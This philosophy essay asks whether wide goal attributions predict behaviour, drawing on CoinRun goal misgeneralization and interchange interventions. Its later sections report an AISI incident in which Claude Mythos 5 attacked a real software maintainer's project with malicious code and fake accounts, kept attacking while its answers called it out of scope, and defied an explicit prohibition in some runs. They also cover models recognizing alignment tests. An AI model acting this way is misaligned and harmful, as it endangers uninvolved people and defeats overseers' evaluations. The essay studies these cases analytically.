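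Using these descriptions also requires different knowledge. An observer who predicts the robot's actions from its wanting to reach the depot doesn't need to look inside the robot or know how it stores coordinates. If she only wants to know whether it will reach the depot, she doesn't need to know where the depot is today. But she does need a reason to think that the stored target is updated when the depot moves. She can't get one by watching the robot in the 90 usual layouts, because both kinds of robot behave the same way in them.

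To predict the robot's actions from its stored target, someone has to find the target in the robot's memory, work out the coordinate system, and read the target again whenever it might have changed. This may take an afternoon with the manual for one robot, and six times as long for a fleet from six manufacturers. If a neural network steers the robot, there may be nobody who knows where to look. Predicting whether the robot will reach the depot also requires knowing the depot's location.

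Testing can reveal which kind of robot it is only if the tests include moved depots. If the observer picks 20 of the 100 layouts at random, there is about a 9.5% chance that the depot is in bay 7 in all of them. The figure of 90 correct predictions for the map robot also depends partly on the warehouse. If the managers start moving the depot every other day, the same description will be right only about half the time, although nothing in the robot has changed.

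A defender of the wide description could add a belief, saying that the map robot wants to reach the depot and believes it is in bay 7. This predicts the robot's movements in all 100 layouts. But someone who wanted to reach the depot and found bay 7 empty would look around or ask, and would not make the same mistake every time. If the robot just stops, and does the same on its next trip, attributing the belief to it only redescribes the stored target.

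### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known case of this kind comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play it using reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent so that it earns more reward (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

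During training, "the agent wants the coin" and "the agent wants to reach the right-hand end" gave the same predictions, so nobody could have told from the training levels alone which would fail when the coin moved. Only the second kept predicting correctly. Both goals are wide, because the end of the level is as much a part of the agent's surroundings as the coin is, so this result doesn't favor narrow content.

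The case also shows that a true explanation of past behavior can fail to predict future behavior. The agents ran to the right because doing so had always led to a coin, which brought the reward. This explanation, of the kind Dretske gave for learned movements, remains true, but it does not predict what the agents will do when the coin is in the middle of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it less often.

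### Whether content matters to a computation

Robots and video game agents run on computers, and this raises a doubt, independent of Twin Earth, about whether content is causally relevant. On a common view, a computer manipulates symbols according to their form, and their meanings make no difference to what it does. If minds are computers too, the meanings of our thoughts may make no difference to what we do.

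In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla (2012) develops a particularly troubling version of this worry from Ned Block's work. He answers it using an interventionist account of causal relevance, and he rejects the view that digital computation is purely formal manipulation of symbols.

The beacon robot shows why an interventionist answer is attractive. If someone moves the depot from bay 7 to bay 12, both the place that the stored target represents and the robot's destination change. But the coordinates in the robot's memory change too, and an opponent will say that they alone caused the change in destination. The same difficulty arose for Weslake's two models of Oscar.

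Gómez Sánchez (2024), in *Does matter mind content?*, argues that this difficulty, which she calls *entanglement*, affects every attempt to establish the relevance of wide content through counterfactuals, including Rescorla's and Yablo's. If an irrelevant property varies together with a relevant one across the possibilities, even a sophisticated counterfactual test will count both as relevant. She thinks neither proportionality nor naturalness easily solves the problem, and suggests that defenders of wide content may have to look instead to the lawful psychological generalizations that explain the counterfactuals.

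As long as the depot's location and the robot's coordinates are entangled, so that they always change together, we can predict the robot's actions from either. It is hard to know how long they will keep changing together, but Gómez Sánchez's suggestion helps. A law connecting them would give us a reason to expect them to change together in new layouts, whereas 90 successes in the usual layout would not.

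### One device, two computations

Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, answer the worry about computation differently. They respond to what they call the *sensitivity argument*: computations in the brain produce behavior, and computations are not sensitive to content, so content is causally irrelevant to behavior. They argue that content can be relevant even if computations are insensitive to it.

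They rely on *computational indeterminacy*, the fact that one physical state can realize several formal structures at once. Suppose an electronic device has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at low, medium or high voltage. The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

We can connect the device to two buttons and a mechanical arm. In one wiring, each button sends a low voltage at rest and a medium voltage when pressed, and the arm moves whenever the output is above low. The arm therefore moves if someone presses either button, so the device works as an OR gate. In another, each button sends medium at rest and high when pressed, and the arm moves only if the output is high. The arm then moves only if someone presses both buttons, so the same device works as an AND gate.

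In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir discusses a device that can be connected to sensors and an arm in different ways. He thinks the OR function explains the arm's movement in one setting and the AND function explains it in the other, although the device is the same. If what the voltages represent helps determine which function the device computes, then content matters to the explanation, even though no part of the circuit responds to content.

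Egan disagrees in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, arguing that the device's response to its inputs is an internal fact determined by its causal organization. The outside facts that matter are causal too, such as how a change in voltage at the sensors affects what the device does. These outside facts may support interpreting the device as representing something, which Egan calls a "gloss", but she argues that this interpretation does not explain the movement or determine which function the device computes.

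Egan seems to be right about this particular device. Someone who knows its input-output table and its wiring can predict every movement of the arm without knowing what the voltages represent. One could also say that the device's function in the larger machine settles what it computes, and a function need not be a kind of content. Indeterminacy shows that the inside of a system may not settle how to describe its computation. Showing that content settles this, rather than wiring or function, requires a further argument.

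We can predict what a system will do without settling whether wide content is causally relevant. For example, "the arm moves when someone presses both buttons" is true of many machines with different circuits, and a factory worker can rely on it without any view about content.

### An interchange intervention, step by step

Researchers can test claims about what happens inside an artificial network more directly than claims about a brain, because they can record and change every number in the network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out a theory of when a simple description correctly captures the causal structure of a complicated system.

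Let *L* be the network and *H* the simpler model that supposedly describes it. Let τ translate the state of the network into a state of the model, and let ω match each permitted intervention *i* on the network with an intervention on the model. The translation is exact if, for every such *i*,

τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)).

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the model. The model then matches the network both in what does happen and in what would happen under those interventions.

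Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of items and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation, either sameness or difference. A simple model of the task checks whether each pair matches, then answers "yes" if the two results agree. Geiger and colleagues build a small network that follows this model. The four items are coded as 0 or 1, and two of the network's internal units handle the second pair. One holds the third number minus the fourth, and the other the fourth minus the third, with 0 replacing any negative result. Both units are 0 when the second pair matches.

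An *interchange intervention* tests whether these two units really do the job of recording whether the second pair matches.

1. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0. Both pairs match, the two units are at 0 and 0, and the network answers "yes".
2. Run it on 1, 1, 0, 1. The second pair no longer matches, and the units are at 0 and 1. Record these values.
3. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0 again, but replace the values of the two units with 0 and 1.
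4. Work out what the simple model predicts. If the first pair matches and the second does not, the answer should be "no".
5. Compare this prediction with the network's output, which is indeed "no", even though both pairs in the input match.

One success is weak evidence, because the model captures the network only if the two agree for every combination of inputs, and also for the units that handle the first pair. The new values always come from a real run on another input, so the test puts the units only into states that some input produces.

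Suppose an engineer does the same with the beacon robot. She records the values that seem to encode its target in a layout where the depot is in bay 12, and copies them into a run where the depot is in bay 7. If the robot drives to bay 12, she has good evidence that it goes where its stored target points. But she doesn't yet have evidence that it wants to reach the depot, since her intervention sent it away from the depot. To test that, she has to move the depot and see whether the stored target changes to match. An interchange between two of the 90 usual layouts would give her no evidence, because the target is the same in both.

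Geiger and colleagues also list three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something in the context of a task. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. The last condition doesn't settle what the map robot's target represents. In the 10 unusual layouts, we can say either that the target misrepresents the location of the depot or that it correctly represents the location of bay 7, and both readings give the same predictions about the robot's wheels.

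Trained networks are harder to test than the small hand-built one. Geiger and his collaborators had earlier trained a network on the task with the two pairs, and could not find groups of units that matched the parts of the simple model. They found the right structure after a rotation, which treats certain weighted combinations of units as the variables instead of the units themselves.

But a researcher who can choose any translation may find whatever she is looking for. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 result by Sutter and others, which implies that every network implements every algorithm if the translation is unrestricted and some minimal conditions hold. An engineer with this much freedom could find a variable for the depot's location in the map robot too. These translations are gerrymandered, like the long disjunctions of internal states that an opponent of wide content might use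 against Yablo.

Geiger and colleagues recommend studying these questions in connection with generalization and prediction. The engineer could apply this by finding her translation using 60 of the layouts, then checking whether it also gives correct results for the other 40, including some in which the depot has moved. There is no particular reason to expect correct results from a translation that merely fits the first 60.

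### What a model answers and what it attacks

The most important predictions at present concern AI agents with access to real computers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on exercises that require a model to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

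UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software it might use). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

At least two wide goals fit what the model did. It may have been trying to get the flag by attacking only targets that belonged to the exercise, and mistaken the maintainer for one. During the run it did call the people it was attacking "personas". Or it may have been trying to get the flag by any route that seemed available. These goals explain the attack about equally well, but only the first predicts that the model will stop once it has clear evidence that the maintainer is an uninvolved person.

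Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a system like this one periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary, so that the record stays short enough for the model to process. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They gave the model each edited summary and either let it continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer. Another program simulated the results of the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

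With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behavior did not track its answers. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition reduced the number of runs in which the model went ahead from 25 to 3, while the facts that would justify a prohibition did not stop it at all. So "it gets the flag by any available route" is too strong a description of its goal. It might be better to say that it takes any route nobody has explicitly prohibited, although a prediction from that description would still have failed 3 times in 25.

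These results also count against using a model's answers to predict its actions. Imagine that the map robot has a screen that always shows the depot's true location, while its wheels follow the old coordinates. Anyone who read the screen would wrongly expect the robot to go to the true location. In Mythos 5, whatever produced the answers responded to the evidence about the maintainer, but whatever produced the attack did not.

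Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. If the model had merely been bad at weighing evidence, one would expect some of its mistakes to suggest that the maintainer was real. The researchers suggest that training may have favored reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets a model finish its task, though they describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect.

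### The same task in eight models

To test how far the behavior extends, Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges. In each one, the model had an authorized target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the reasoning the models wrote while working, to see why models stopped short of this in the other runs. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

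| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

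All eight models were trying to complete the same kind of challenge, so they arguably shared a wide goal. That goal does not program for attacking outsiders, since some models attacked far more often than others. But all eight frequently investigated an outsider as a possible way in. The goal is a fairly good predictor of this earlier, more innocent step, even across models whose internal workings differ in ways that nobody could list.

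Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it found or expected practical obstacles, and Opus 5.5 because it judged an attack out of scope or harmful. If these reasons are genuine, GPT-5.5 should attempt the attack more often when it is made easier, while Opus 5.5 should go on refusing. Their past behavior, scored at 0% for both, is not enough to predict this difference, which is the kind of modal information that Jackson and Pettit thought a process explanation could leave out. However, the researchers know the reasons only from what the models wrote, and acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify them.

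### Running the duplicate

In some ways the AISI experiments favor narrow content. The maintainer was a real person in the original incident, but in the replays there was only text from a simulator. The model could receive much the same text in both settings and send much the same commands. Whether anyone was in danger depended on where the commands went. This is close to a Twin Earth case, except that the researchers actually built the second environment. They could learn about the incident from the replays only because the model's behavior depended on the text it received, whether or not that text came from a person.

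This fits Egan's narrow explanations of wide effects and Gaukroger's claim that intrinsic properties plus context predict at least as well as wide content. It is hard to predict people this way because nobody can know all their intrinsic properties. But a researcher who has a copy of an AI model can predict what the model will do by giving the copy the same text and watching its response, even if she can't identify any of its internal states.

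But the copy needs the text in advance. An evaluator cannot supply it for a long task on the open internet, because what the model reads depends on its earlier actions and on how other people and programs respond. She can still predict that a model trying to get a flag will look for another way in when the obvious one closes, even if she doesn't know what that way will be. Similarly, the beacon robot's owner can predict where the robot will end up even if she doesn't know tomorrow's layout and so can't compute its path.

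A replay is also a poor duplicate if the model can distinguish it from the original. In 89% of the simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% may not show what it would do on the real internet. Mythos 5 wrote this in less than 10% of its runs. Anthropic's newer models suspected that the challenge was an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and they attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of this improvement comes from better alignment and how much from the models' recognizing a test.

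Two descriptions fit the newer models' good behavior. They may avoid harming outsiders in general, or only when they suspect a test of alignment. If every scenario an evaluator uses makes the models suspect a test, she is in the same position as someone who has watched the warehouse robot only in the 90 usual layouts. To tell the descriptions apart, she would need scenarios in which a model did not suspect a test but could still attack.
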